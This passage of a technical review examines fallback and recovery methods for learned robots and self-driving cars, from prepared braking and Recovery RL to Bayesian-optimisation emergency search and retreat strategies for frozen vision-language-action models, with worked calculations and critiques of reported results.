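For example, suppose a car is approaching an obstacle at 50 kilometres per hour and its backup controller brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car needs about 14 metres to stop, so a switch that starts the brakes 15 metres from the obstacle leaves about a metre to spare. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only half that deceleration, the car needs about 28 metres and hits the obstacle at roughly 34 kilometres per hour. Engineers can avoid this by assuming the worst road surface, but then the backup controller takes over much earlier on dry roads. If the sensors do not detect the obstacle, the switch never triggers.

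*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) applied a looser version of this idea to vision. A small robot car used a neural network to predict, from a camera image, how likely a planned movement was to end in a collision. As in Maguire and colleagues' detector, an autoencoder checked whether the image resembled the training data. If the reconstruction error was too high, the robot ignored the prediction and used a hand-written rule that kept its speed low enough to stop in time.

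In familiar kinds of places, the learned predictions let the robot drive 50 per cent faster than it could under the cautious rule alone. In unfamiliar places it slowed down and kept going, collecting images that Richter and Roy could use to retrain the network. A false alarm therefore did little more than slow the robot, so the designers could use a sensitive detector. The cautious rule still needs a reliable measurement of the free space ahead, which a glass door could prevent as easily in a familiar building as in a new one.

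### A recovery policy learned from staged failures

Some tasks are too complicated for a hand-written backup. When a robot lifts one block out of a pile without toppling the others, for example, the outcome depends on friction and contact that are hard to model. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) trains the fallback as well as the task policy. The task policy pursues the reward, and the recovery policy only tries to reduce danger. The method is meant to protect robots while they learn a new task, but a robot already in use could also have both policies.

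The switch depends on a learned estimate of risk:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the current state and a is the proposed action, while s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The value c is 1 if the current state breaks a constraint, such as touching an obstacle, and 0 otherwise. The discount γ makes later violations count for less. If a violation is certain k steps from now, Q equals γᵏ. With illustrative values of γ = 0.8 and an alarm threshold of 0.3, the robot would react to a certain violation up to five steps ahead. A higher γ gives earlier warnings, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that setting it too high spreads the estimated risk so widely that safe and unsafe states become hard to tell apart.

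The system works in this order:

1. Engineers collect examples of violations. For the navigation tasks, they placed the agent in various spots and steered it towards the nearest obstacle.
2. They train the risk estimate and the recovery policy on these examples, before the agent starts on its task.
3. At every step, the task policy proposes an action and the agent computes its Q.
4. If Q is at or below the threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses a different one.
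5. The agent adds the outcome to its data and keeps updating both policies and the risk estimate.

When the recovery policy steps in, the task policy's training data still record the action that the task policy proposed, so the task policy can learn that its dangerous proposals do not help it make progress. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared the method with five others in six simulated settings, using the ratio of task successes to constraint violations. Their method's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best. They also tested it on a da Vinci surgical research robot, which had to bring its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles. In that test, with three runs per method, the ratio was three times that of the next best. More successes or fewer violations can raise the ratio, so it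 does not show how safe the robot is in absolute terms.

Most of the benefit came from the advance training on staged violations. In the block-lifting task, performance fell sharply when the researchers left out this training, and much less when they only stopped the later updates. One thousand recorded steps were enough for good results, although the main experiments used 20,000.

The failures are more informative for emergencies. In most of the tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the risk estimate had given a warning but the recovery policy could not prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the same warning could be used to call a human supervisor. That would work for a robot arm that can pause, but it would be little help in a car one second from impact.

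The threshold rule also doesn't check whether a situation is new. An agent that has only hit walls in training may assign a low risk to a hazard that looks nothing like a wall, so the recovery policy never starts. A detector like Richter and Roy's could flag the unfamiliar input, but the recovery policy would not have been trained on it either, so the robot would still need a simpler fallback.

### A ladder of fallbacks

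A robot that has stopped safely may still be stuck. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a failed attempt can leave a robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue. It then needs a way to recover, end the task safely or get assistance. The ladder that Zhong and colleagues proposed in August 2026, from stopping to calling an operator, serves this purpose. The robot is supposed to go through the steps until one succeeds. Since their verified stop is always available, this makes sense only if "success" means that the robot can continue its task.

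A check much like the switch in Simplex keeps the stop available. Before the robot moves, the fixed rule also tests whether it could still brake safely after the movement. If the rule checked only for collisions during the next movement, the robot could reach a position from which every further option was bad.

Zhong and colleagues tested the design on ten simulated manipulation tasks, with 600 attempts for each version:

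| Version | Task success | Collisions | Stuck | Fallback used |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No safety check | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Simple collision check | 53% | 11% | 14% | 6% |
| Full safety rule | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Full rule, random choice of action | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |
| Full rule and learned ranking of actions | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

The full rule prevented most collisions, but the robot got stuck more often. It got stuck less when a learned model ranked the permitted actions by their likely progress and risk. When actions were chosen at random, the robot had fewer collisions than with no safety check but completed less than a third of its tasks. The collision rate alone would make that version look like an improvement. Zhong and colleagues therefore ask for a separate fallback figure for each step of the ladder, though their own results give only a combined one. A combined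 figure of 8 per cent could mean that the robot briefly backed up in those attempts or that it needed an operator.

The complete system still collided in 3 per cent of attempts, even though its actions had to pass the safety rule. The results come from the company that developed the system, and the company has not yet tried it on a real robot.

### The case for preparing in advance

Prepared fallbacks are fast, and stopping requires no search. On the robot's own computer, Zhong and colleagues' safety rule took 14 milliseconds, while the whole decision, including the learned ranking, typically took 590 milliseconds. A car at 20 kilometres per hour travels 8 centimetres in 14 milliseconds and more than 3 metres in 590.

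Engineers can also test prepared fallbacks thoroughly. They can measure a car's stopping distance at every speed, on wet and dry roads, with worn tyres and a full load. The results apply whether the obstacle is a parked lorry or a vending machine, because stopping distance does not depend on the obstacle.

Stopping is often enough. In Maguire and colleagues' driving tests at 20 kilometres per hour, full braking at the alarm would have avoided a typical collision. A method that works out its response during the emergency should have to outperform both full braking and driving straight on.

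Braking cannot resolve every emergency. A faster car may not have enough room to stop, and a drone above a crowd cannot simply stop flying. Designers can add more fallbacks, but each addition gives the agent another chance to choose the wrong one, as the Cruise car did.

### Limiting the harm when no fallback works

Every fallback described so far requires an alarm and a machine that still responds to commands. If a robot's gripper suddenly loses power, the robot may drop the cup it is holding before any alarm is raised, and the gripper may no longer respond. In *Failing Gracefully* (August 2026), Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues accept that some failures will happen without warning, and plan ordinary movements so that these failures do less damage. For example, a robot carrying a bottle of hot water past someone in a hallway can hold it on the side away from them.

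The planner chooses a sequence of states x₁, …, x_T that minimises

Σₜ [ V(xₜ, xₜ₋₁) + w Σᵢ Σⱼ Pₜ(xₜ, eᵢ, rⱼ | failure) · S(eᵢ, rⱼ) ].

V is the cost of moving from one state to the next. The index i runs over the people and objects nearby, and j over the parts of the robot that could do harm: its body, the object it carries, and the contents of that object. P is the probability that part rⱼ harms entity eᵢ if a failure occurs at time t, S is the severity of that harm, and w is the weight given to harm relative to efficiency. The formula omits the probability of the failure itself because the method assumes the robot can neither predict nor prevent it.

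To estimate P, Nguyen and colleagues draw a box around the carried object and one around each thing nearby. They measure how much the two boxes overlap when seen from above, then divide that area by the area of the smaller box. If the object is above something fragile and the overlap covers half of the smaller box, P is 0.5. With a severity of 10, that moment adds 5 to the predicted harm.

They also built FailBench, a simulator that can inject faults into a robot's motors, sensors, gripper or power supply at any moment and record what the robot hits. The published test covers only dropped objects. A simulated arm carried one object across a table to place it on another, along four different paths. The researchers assigned each thing on the table a severity of 10 or 2 by hand. They ran each path 60 times with a 25 per cent chance of a drop, which means about 15 drops per path.

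| Path | Motion cost | Predicted harm | Total cost (w = 1) | Observed harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The prediction was right about which path was safest and which was most harmful. However, the observed harm was about 10 times the predicted value for path 1 and about 13 times for path 2, and path 1 was much worse than path 3 even though its predicted harm was slightly lower. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such mismatches to the complexity of real failures and say that their geometric estimate needs refinement. The estimate is based on what lies directly below the object, but a dropped object can bounce or roll. Chance may also explain part of the difference, because there were so few drops.

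The planner's choice also depends on w. At w = 1, it chooses path 2 because it is slightly shorter than path 3, although path 2 caused 14 times as much observed harm. Path 3 becomes the better choice once w exceeds about 1.2, and path 4 once it exceeds about 4.7 (calculated from the reported values). Whoever sets w must decide how much extra movement to accept to avoid breaking an object, using harm predictions that were wrong by a factor of ten for half of the paths.

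The method is most useful where a small detour avoids a large harm, and it protects people even when the robot's monitor misses the failure. But it assumes that the robot can identify everything around it and judge how easily each thing would break. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a model trained on images and text could estimate both from the robot's camera. Such a model might recognise that a wine glass is fragile, but it could misjudge an object unlike anything in its training data.

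## Searching for a safe action during the emergency

Maguire and colleagues' response generator chooses actions after the alarm, whereas a prepared fallback fixes the agent's options in advance. The generator tries an action, measures how the camera's view changes, and uses the result to choose the next action. It needs no accurate model of the surroundings and no examples of earlier emergencies. Its only measure of success is the reconstruction error, which tends to be low when the scene resembles the training images.

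A response lasts 30 time steps, so the car gets at most 30 trials, and it keeps moving during all of them. The search therefore uses Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the best input to an unknown function in as few trials as possible. It combines a statistical model that predicts the results of untried actions with a rule for choosing the next one to try.

### Predicting the result of an untried action

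In the driving tests, an action is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. The first controls the pedals, from full braking at 0 to full throttle at 1, with neither pedal pressed at 0.5. The second controls the steering, from full left at 0 to full right at 1. The pair (0, 0.5) means braking as hard as possible in a straight line. The unknown function maps each pair to the resulting change in reconstruction error.

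Gaussian-process regression can estimate this function from a few trials. It assumes that similar actions tend to have similar results, but not that the function is a straight line or has any other particular shape. A kernel function k(a, b) expresses this assumption as a covariance between the results of actions a and b, which falls as the distance between the actions grows. Maguire and colleagues used the Matérn kernel, a common choice.

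The model treats the results of any set of actions as draws from a joint normal distribution. After n trials with measured results y, its prediction for a new action a* is a normal distribution with this mean and variance:

μ(a*) = k* K⁻¹ y

σ²(a*) = k(a*, a*) − k* K⁻¹ k*ᵀ

K is an n × n matrix of covariances between the actions tried so far, with the measurement noise variance added to its diagonal. The row k* contains the covariances between the new action and each old one. The mean μ is the best estimate of the result, and the variance σ² measures that estimate's uncertainty.

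The researchers started each response with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.01 for every action, and a noise variance of 0.01. Suppose the car first turns slightly to the right and the error rises by 0.2. The model then predicts a rise of 0.1 for the same action, because it attributes half of the measured rise to noise, and the variance of that prediction falls to 0.005. For an action whose result has a correlation of 0.5 with this one's, it predicts a rise of 0.05, with a variance of 0.00875. For a very different action, such as braking hard to the left, the prediction stays close to 0 and the variance close to 0.01.

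### Deciding what to try next

If the car always chose the action with the best predicted result, it might settle for a slight right turn and never discover that hard braking works better. If it always chose the most uncertain action, it would never use what it had learned. Bayesian optimisation balances the two with an acquisition function, which gives every possible action a score. Maguire and colleagues used the upper confidence bound:

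α(a) = μ(a) + √(β σ²(a))

A larger β gives more weight to uncertainty, so it encourages the car to explore.

This formula is meant for a quantity that should be as large as possible, whereas the car needs the change in error to be as small as possible. If μ is the predicted change in error, an action with a high score is one that may make the error rise quickly, such as driving straight at the obstacle. Choosing the lowest score instead would avoid uncertain actions, so the car would hardly explore. The standard rule for minimisation is to choose the action with the smallest value of

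μ(a) − √(β σ²(a)).

This is equivalent to reversing the sign of every measured change and then choosing the highest upper confidence bound. The paper mentions neither step, but the program presumably included one of them, since the car avoided obstacles far more often than with random actions.

### One cycle of the search

Each time step of the response goes as follows:

1. The car applies the chosen action for one step, or 0.05 seconds.
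2. The camera takes a new image, the autoencoder redraws it, and the program computes the reconstruction error.
3. The program smooths the recent errors and subtracts the previous smoothed value from the latest one. The difference is the change in error that it assigns to the action.
4. It adds the action and the change to its record, adjusts the older results for their age, and updates the Gaussian process.
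5. A numerical optimiser searches the range of possible actions for the one with the best score, which the car applies next.

Smoothing is necessary because the autoencoder's random sampling makes the error fluctuate even when the scene is still. But the smoothed error also depends on earlier frames, so it partly reflects earlier actions.

The car's momentum makes it even harder to tell which action caused a change. At 20 kilometres per hour, the car covers about 28 centimetres in one step. Braking fully for one step at 7 metres per second squared shortens the distance covered in the next step by less than 2 centimetres (calculated), which may be hard to detect in a 64-by-64-pixel image. The effect of braking becomes obvious only after several steps, and by then the program may have switched to another action and attributed the improvement to that one.

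Step 5 also has to be fast. In the experiments, the simulator advanced to the next frame after the car had applied its action, so a slow calculation might not have mattered. A real car would have to complete the whole cycle in 50 milliseconds to keep the same rate. The Gaussian process is unlikely to prevent this, since it never handles more than 30 measurements, but Maguire and colleagues report no computing times.

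### Why the method uses the change in error

Maguire and colleagues search for the action that minimises the change in reconstruction error, rather than the error itself, because in some emergencies no action can lower the error. If a garbage container blocks the road and the car cannot go round it, the container fills more and more of the image, and the error rises, until the car stops. Braking slows the rise, and the error levels off at a high value once the car is stationary, so the search will favour braking. If there is room to go round, the same search can find actions that make the change negative, because the error falls as the car turns away.

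The error itself would also be a poor way to compare actions tried at different moments, because a good action close to the obstacle can leave the error higher than a bad action further away. Using the change in error reduces this problem but does not remove it. An object's area in the image is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is its distance, so at speed v the area grows at a rate roughly proportional to v/d³. Suppose a car has braked to half its speed and is now half as far from the obstacle. The obstacle's area in the image is then growing four times as fast as before. If the error follows this area, braking will look worse than the inaction that preceded it.

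### Discounting old measurements

Because the effect of an action changes as the car moves, Maguire and colleagues penalise older measurements before they update the Gaussian process. For a measurement taken τ steps earlier, the penalty is

q = 6.15 ln(τ) + 0.1.

The penalty, q, is 0.1 after one step, 4.4 after two and 10.0 after five. In the general description of the method, the penalty depends on both the measured change and its age, but the formula used in the experiments includes only the age. Presumably the program adds q to the measured change, so that an old result looks worse than it did at the time.

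These penalties are large. On one test road, the alarm threshold was only about 9 above the normal error, so a penalty of 4.4 could easily outweigh any real difference between two actions. On this reading, the penalty can also steer the search away from braking even when braking is working. If the car brakes fully for several steps in a row, the model combines the newest braking result with older ones that look worse at every step, so its prediction for braking gets worse.

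A gentler method would increase the noise variance of old measurements, so that they lose influence without counting as evidence against the action. Maguire and colleagues did not test their method without the penalty, so their results do not show whether the penalty helped.

### How exploration fades

An emergency leaves little time for experiments, so the researchers reduce β as the response goes on. Their formula is β(t) = 0.07 − 0.0028t², where t is the number of steps since the response began:

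| Step | Time since the alarm | β |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.00 s | 0.0700 |
| 1 | 0.05 s | 0.0672 |
| 2 | 0.10 s | 0.0588 |
| 3 | 0.15 s | 0.0448 |
| 4 | 0.20 s | 0.0252 |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 0.0000 |

From step 5 onwards, β stays at zero and the car takes the action with the best predicted result. It therefore explores deliberately for the first five of the 30 steps.

However, the car may go on trying new actions after that. The model starts by predicting no change in error for every action. When the car is closing on an obstacle, most actions it has tried will have been followed by a rise in error. An action unlike any of them still has a prediction near zero, so it looks better than the actions the car has tried, even without a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus may have mattered little. With the starting variance of 0.01, it is at most √(0.07 × 0.01), or about 0.026, though it could have been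 larger if the program re-estimated the variance during the response.

Maguire and colleagues say they chose these functions only to demonstrate the method. They suggest that designers could tune the functions, or that an agent could start with cautious values and learn better ones online.

### Results in the driving simulator

The researchers placed nine stationary obstacles, one at a time, in five parts of the simulated city. They compared the system's emergency response with one of the same length that chose pedal and steering values at random at every step. At 20 kilometres per hour, the complete system was active, including the alarm. At 30, the researchers triggered both responses by hand at the same place, so that only the choice of actions differed.

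The table shows how often the car avoided a collision. The last four obstacles stood on curved roads.

| Obstacle | Search, 20 km/h | Random, 20 km/h | Search, 30 km/h | Random, 30 km/h |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Green car | 80% | 10% | 82% | 5% |
| Garbage container | 65% | 20% | 90% | 25% |
| Motorcycle | 75% | 35% | 75% | 10% |
| Red car | 75% | 50% | 80% | 25% |
| Vending machine | 75% | 25% | 85% | 70% |
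| Blue car | 45% | 5% | 55% | 40% |
| Cash machine | 75% | 30% | 70% | 25% |
| Orange car | 70% | 25% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Street sign | 80% | 15% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| Average | 71% | 24% | 68.8% | 25% |

With no response, the success rate was 0 per cent, because the researchers had switched off the collision avoidance of the simulator's autopilot.

The search clearly did better than chance. It had the higher success rate for every obstacle at both speeds, and the averages cover 180 runs of the search at the lower speed and 300 at the higher one. Most individual figures come from only 20 runs, so they are much less certain. For example, a success rate of 75 per cent in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate between about 51 and 91 per cent. The difference between 85 and 70 per cent for the vending machine at 30 kilometres per hour is only three runs.

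The automatic alarm set the start time of the response in one set of tests and a person set it in the other, so the similar averages at the two speeds do not mean that speed hardly matters.

For the green car, Maguire and colleagues also plotted the error during the response. With the search, the change in error stayed lower and peaked later than with random actions or no response. In some runs the change became negative as the car turned towards the neighbouring lane and the obstacle left its view. The error itself levelled off at a lower value.

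Random actions are a weak baseline, though. If the program drew the values evenly from their range, throttle and brake would largely cancel out over 30 steps, as would steering left and right. The car would wobble towards the obstacle at roughly its original speed. A method could beat this just by finding a useful direction and keeping to it for a while.

The measure of success also covers only whether the car avoided a collision, not whether it left its lane or how hard it swerved. Each test has a single stationary obstacle on the road, so the results provide little evidence about how the search would handle oncoming traffic in the lane the car turns into.

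### Why curved roads were harder

At 30 kilometres per hour, the search succeeded in an average of 82 per cent of runs for the first five obstacles, but only 52 per cent for the four on curved roads (calculated from the reported rates). Maguire and colleagues explain that the side on which the car tries to pass the obstacle matters much more on a curve. The car needs little steering to leave the curve roughly straight ahead, but it has to steer much more sharply to turn further into the curve, and sometimes it did not steer sharply enough.

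The car avoided smaller obstacles more often. On the same curve at 30 kilometres per hour, it avoided the cash machine in 70 per cent of runs and the wider blue car in 55 per cent. On the other curve, it avoided the street sign in 57.5 per cent of runs and the orange car in 25 per cent. The researchers say some failures were near misses in which the car was attempting a sensible manoeuvre.

Full braking does not depend on choosing the correct side, so the poor results on curves suggest that the search often selected steering, or steering with partial braking, when it could have stopped the car.

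### The 2022 version

*A-EMS* (Maguire, Ketz and colleagues, 2022) presents a successor called the Autonomous Emergency Management System. It keeps the central idea of choosing actions one after another to minimise the rise in reconstruction error, and again uses a modified form of Bayesian optimisation. The paper demonstrates the system in several emergencies in a simulated driving application.

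The clearest difference is that A-EMS needs between 30 and 80 measurements, while the 2021 system needed about 30. At the earlier system's rate of 20 measurements per second, A-EMS would take 4 seconds to collect 80. A car travelling at a steady 20 kilometres per hour covers 22 metres in that time (calculated), so it would hit an obstacle 8 metres ahead before the search finished. A search that needs all 80 measurements can therefore work only if the emergency develops more slowly than this or the car slows down during the search.

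The method was part of a larger project on machines that keep learning after deployment, funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The project's final report, *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)* (Pilly, 2022), gives nearly the same results, with about 70 per cent success against 25 per cent for random actions. Pilly, a co-author of both papers, also reports 0 per cent for an agent trained to drive by reinforcement learning without obstacles. The 2021 paper attributes its 0 per cent to the simulator's autopilot with collision avoidance switched off. If the report's figure comes from a separate test, it is stronger evidence of the problem, because nobody would have scripted that agent to keep driving.

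The project also tried to shorten the search by retrieving a response that had worked in a similar emergency. Pilly reports that, in the video game Space Invaders, the program searched 20,000 stored emergencies for matches to 2,000 new ones. It compared compressed versions of the images, and its matches agreed with a full pixel-by-pixel comparison only about 10 per cent of the time. It did much better when the new emergencies closely resembled stored ones.

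### The missing comparison with braking

Without the search, an engineer would more obviously keep the same alarm and apply the brakes fully when it goes off than install random actions or inaction. Full braking was one of the actions the search could select, but the 2021 paper reports no test of it as a fixed response.

It would probably have done well. With the same assumed brakes as before, which slow the car by 7 metres per second squared, the car would stop within about 2.2 metres from 20 kilometres per hour and 5 metres from 30. In the slower tests, the alarm came at 8 metres on average, so a steady deceleration of 2 metres per second squared would have been just enough to stop in time (all calculated).

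Two details could weaken this conclusion. The 8 metres is an average, and some alarms came later. The distance may also be measured between the centres of the car and the obstacle. With a parked car ahead, the gap between the bumpers could then be less than 4 metres, enough to stop from 20 kilometres per hour but not from 30. But neither detail makes it likely that full braking would have failed in 29 per cent of the slower runs, as the search did. For the faster tests, the paper does not give the distance to the obstacle when the response began.

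Other researchers have built braking safeguards in the same simulator. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling of Perception Error* (2022) uses a simplified version of one of CARLA's standard driving programs, which applies the emergency brakes when an obstacle is within 10 metres. In *ReSonAte* (2021), a safeguard overrides the normal controller when the car's estimated stopping distance exceeds the distance its radar measures. Radar can measure the distance to a vending machine without recognising it, so this kind of safeguard does not depend on the obstacle being familiar. However, Maguire and colleagues' car had only a camera, so it would need an extra sensor.

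Maguire and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They write that they wanted to show that reducing uncertainty in the observations can guide an agent through situations it was not trained for, rather than to build the best obstacle-avoidance system for a car. The method does not use the knowledge that the agent is a car or that the object is an obstacle, but designers could add such knowledge for a particular application.

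This is a reasonable defence of the method, but the experiments give it little support. A general method is most valuable when the obvious response fails, and in all nine tests the obvious response to the obstacle would probably have worked. A better test would be a car whose brakes have failed, where the search might discover from the camera images that steering still works. Other tests could reverse the steering or require the car to accelerate out of danger. If the search did well in those cases, it would matter much less that it succeeds less often than braking when the obstacle is a vending machine.

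### The cost of exploring in an emergency

Engineers often use Bayesian optimisation when each trial takes a lot of time or material, for example when they adjust a machine that needs hours to produce a sample. After a bad trial, they can reset the machine and try again. A car in an emergency cannot return to its previous position, so each trial uses up some of the remaining distance, and a bad one can make every later option worse.

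The first trial is close to a guess because, before the car has any measurements, the model predicts the same result and uncertainty for every action, so all actions score the same. Since half of the pedal range is throttle, the car may start by accelerating towards the obstacle unless the designers specify where the search should begin.

At the speeds in the experiments, this probably does little harm. The five exploratory steps take 0.25 seconds, in which a car at 20 kilometres per hour travels 1.4 metres. If the car braked fully at once, it could stop within 8 metres from a speed of about 38 kilometres per hour. Exploring for 0.25 seconds first, without slowing down, would lower that speed to about 32, assuming the same brakes.

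The risk of exploring rises quickly with speed. At 100 kilometres per hour, the car travels 7 metres during the exploratory steps, and a full turn of the steering wheel could make it skid. Real brakes and steering also take time to respond, so the car might go through several trials before it could detect the effect of any of them. Slower steps would give clearer measurements but allow fewer trials.

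Some agents can't risk even one bad trial. A robot arm that has closed on a person's hand should not test movements to learn which ones increase the pressure. Its designers would have to exclude some actions in advance, but this requires knowledge about the emergency that the method is supposed to do without. For instance, excluding the throttle would make the search safer for a car in front of a vending machine, but useless for a car that has to get off a railway crossing.

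The designers could instead choose the order of the trials and have the car start with full braking, held for perhaps five steps so that the effect has time to show in the images. If the error then rose more slowly, the car would keep braking. If it kept rising as fast as before, the car would start searching, since the brakes might have failed or the danger might be moving toward the car. In an ordinary emergency, this would preserve nearly all the benefit of a prepared stop. If braking didn't help, the search would start a quarter of a second later than it does now.

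## Steering back to familiar conditions

Maguire and colleagues' search tends to lead the agent back towards scenes that resemble its training images, but only by trial and error. An agent can head for familiar conditions more directly if it has a record of them and a way to reach them. Once there, it can return control to its trained policy, so it doesn't have to learn how to work in the unfamiliar situation.

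Some methods compute a new movement from the agent's current state. Others store the agent's path and replay it in reverse. The stored path was free of obstacles when the agent travelled it, but it can only lead back to where the agent came from.

### Moving towards the training data

In *Back to the Manifold*, Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022) trained a robot arm by behaviour cloning, in which a network copies the actions a person took in recorded demonstrations. A small error can take such a robot slightly outside the demonstrated positions, where its next error is likely to be larger. The researchers therefore added a recovery policy, which computes movements that push the gripper back towards those positions.

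The robot observes images, and a direction in the space of pixels does not correspond to any particular movement of the arm. The method gets round this as follows:

1. An encoder E turns each image into three numbers. Training pushes it to satisfy E(s′) = E(s) + a, where s is the image before action a and s′ is the image after it. Each action moves the gripper by some distance in some direction, so the three numbers end up tracking the gripper's position.
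2. A second network estimates ρ(z), the density of demonstrated positions around the point z = E(s), as a weighted sum of Gaussian distributions. It takes into account the first image of the attempt and whether the gripper is open, because the useful positions depend on where the object is and whether the robot is holding it.
3. The recovery action is π_R(s) = η ∇ρ(E(s)). The gradient ∇ρ points in the direction in which the density rises fastest, and η sets the size of the movement. Since a change in z equals a movement of the gripper, the robot can use the gradient directly as a command.
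4. The robot carries out the blend w π(s) + (1 − w) π_R(s), where π is the trained policy and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the density.

There is no separate alarm, because control shifts gradually from one policy to the other.

Suppose, for example, that the gripper moves along a line, one unit is 10 centimetres, and the demonstrated positions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The gradient of the density is then −zρ(z). If someone pushes the gripper 20 centimetres to the right, z is 2, ρ is 0.054 and the gradient is −0.108. With η = 5, the recovery action is 5.4 centimetres to the left. If w is 0.2 and the trained policy proposes moving 2 centimetres to the right, the gripper moves about 3.9 centimetres to the left.

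But after a push of 40 centimetres, the same formula gives a recovery action of only 0.3 millimetres, because the density is almost flat that far from familiar conditions. Using the gradient of ln ρ instead would solve this, since it equals −z in the example and so grows in magnitude with distance.

The published formula for the weight also looks wrong. It is w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ρ + ε)/τ)), with ε = 2 and τ = 0.5. A density cannot be negative, so w would never fall below 0.98 and the recovery policy would have almost no influence. The program presumably subtracted ε or used the logarithm of the density, since the recovery policy clearly changed the results:

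| Task on the real robot | Trained policy alone | With recovery |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pick up an object and drop it in a bin | 25% | 55% |
| Same task, training actions shifted by one step | 0% | 50% |
| Same task, gripper pushed aside at the start | 10% | 70% |
| Push the object to a target | 20% | 25% |

The push test is the closest to an emergency. The researchers moved the gripper in a random direction and placed the object where the trained policy could normally complete the task. The test with shifted actions suggests that the method does more than recover. The trained policy never succeeded there on its own, so the recovery policy must have supplied much of the skill. This is plausible because the density depends on the object's position, so moving towards denser states also guides the gripper to the object.

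Reichlin and colleagues note that the encoder can transfer between tasks only if the other objects around the robot stay the same. The method can therefore correct an unfamiliar gripper position, but an unfamiliar obstacle on the table could distort the encoder's output and send the gripper in the wrong direction.

### Large robot models that stay as they are

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It usually produces these in chunks, short sequences that the robot completes before querying the model again. These models learn mostly from successful demonstrations, so their training contains little about recovering from failures. Doubling the time limit on a set of long simulated tasks raised the success rates of three models by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points (Landeg and Tambe, 2026, *If at First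 You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*).

Since retraining would come too late, several groups leave such a model frozen, meaning that they do not change its parameters, and add recovery from outside. Their triggers differ:

- Landeg and Tambe train a small network to estimate the probability that the current attempt will fail. It reads the frozen model's internal activations and learns from thousands of the model's own attempts, each labelled only as a success or a failure.
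- Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLoop*, forecast hazards. From recent images, joint positions and the proposed action, their network predicts how likely a hazard is and how soon it will occur. It makes separate predictions for the robot's body, such as a collision, and for objects, such as a drop. It needs labelled examples of hazards.
- Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Recovery*, measure novelty inside the model. They calculate how far its internal representation of the next action lies from those recorded in successful runs, allowing for the normal variation and correlation between its components. Recovery starts when this distance exceeds the 95th percentile of normal values three times in a row.

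The last trigger needs no examples of failure, which makes it the best suited of the three to unforeseen situations. But engineers have to calibrate it separately for each task.

### Replaying the way back

Landeg and Tambe's controller responds to an alarm by retracing the arm's recent path. It stores the movements the arm made rather than the ones the model commanded, because if an object had blocked the arm, reversing the commands would undo a movement that never happened. The controller also replays the gripper's commands in reverse, so a long enough retreat releases an object at about the point where the arm grasped it. After the retreat, which lasts 50 steps in the simplest version, the model tries again.

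On the long simulated tasks, retreating to familiar conditions after an alarm raised success from 61.0 to 68.4 per cent for SmolVLA, a small model, from 85.3 to 92.4 per cent for π0-FAST, and from 94.7 to 96.3 per cent for π0.5. Time spent retreating counted towards the time limit, which was the same for the unassisted models. Across all four sets of tasks, only 29 of 30,000 attempts failed without an alarm from the detector, so most of the remaining failures came after a retreat had been triggered.

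Retreating can also spoil an attempt that would have succeeded. Let F be the share of attempts that fail without help and S the share that succeed. If retreats rescue a fraction c of the failures and spoil a fraction b of the successes, the success rate changes by

cF − bS.

On the long tasks, π0.5 fails 5.3 per cent of the time (F) and succeeds 94.7 per cent of the time (S). Spoiling 1 per cent of its successes would cancel the benefit of rescuing 18 per cent of its failures (calculated), so the alarm has to be more selective when the trained policy is better. In one setting, with a lower alarm threshold and retreats of up to 150 steps, the controller reduced π0.5's success rate by 1.9 percentage points compared with no recovery.

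A mobile robot can sometimes do better than going straight back. Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, use the unfamiliar part of the image to choose a direction of retreat. Unlike the methods for frozen models, theirs retrains the navigation policy from scratch on its original data. The policy has an encoder like the one in Maguire and colleagues' detector, but uses its output to predict the right action instead of redrawing the image. The alarm goes off when that output diverges strongly from a standard normal distribution. The response then goes as follows:

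1. A technique called Grad-CAM traces the alarm back through the network and produces a heatmap of the image regions that contributed most to it.
2. The program divides the heatmap into left, middle and right strips and adds up the values in each.
3. If the right strip exceeds a threshold, the robot turns left. If the left strip does, it turns right. Otherwise, it replays its recent actions in reverse.
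4. If the alarm persists after a set number of attempts, the robot stops and asks for help.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, against a "blind" version that chose its corrective actions at random. When a moving obstacle such as a pedestrian suddenly appeared close by, each version detected it in 18 of 20 trials. The informed version recovered in 17 of those 18 cases and the blind one in 11. In cluttered spots that the robot could leave with a few short movements, the informed version succeeded 75 per cent of the time and the blind one 55 per cent. The informed version sometimes failed there because the heatmap highlighted the wrong region and sent the robot back into the trap.

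Both versions had the same detector, so the difference between them comes from the choice of movement. Maguire and colleagues' reconstruction error reduces the whole image to one number, which discards where the unfamiliar object is. A heatmap could have helped their car choose which side to try first.

### Computing a way back into the task

An agent can return to a stored position without retracing its path. In Lou and colleagues' system, a small network chooses about once a second whether to continue, save the current arm position or roll back. To roll back, the robot selects the stored position with the lowest predicted risk, excluding very recent ones, and plans a new collision-free path to it. The model then proposes a new action. Since many of these models choose actions partly at random, the second attempt may differ from the first.

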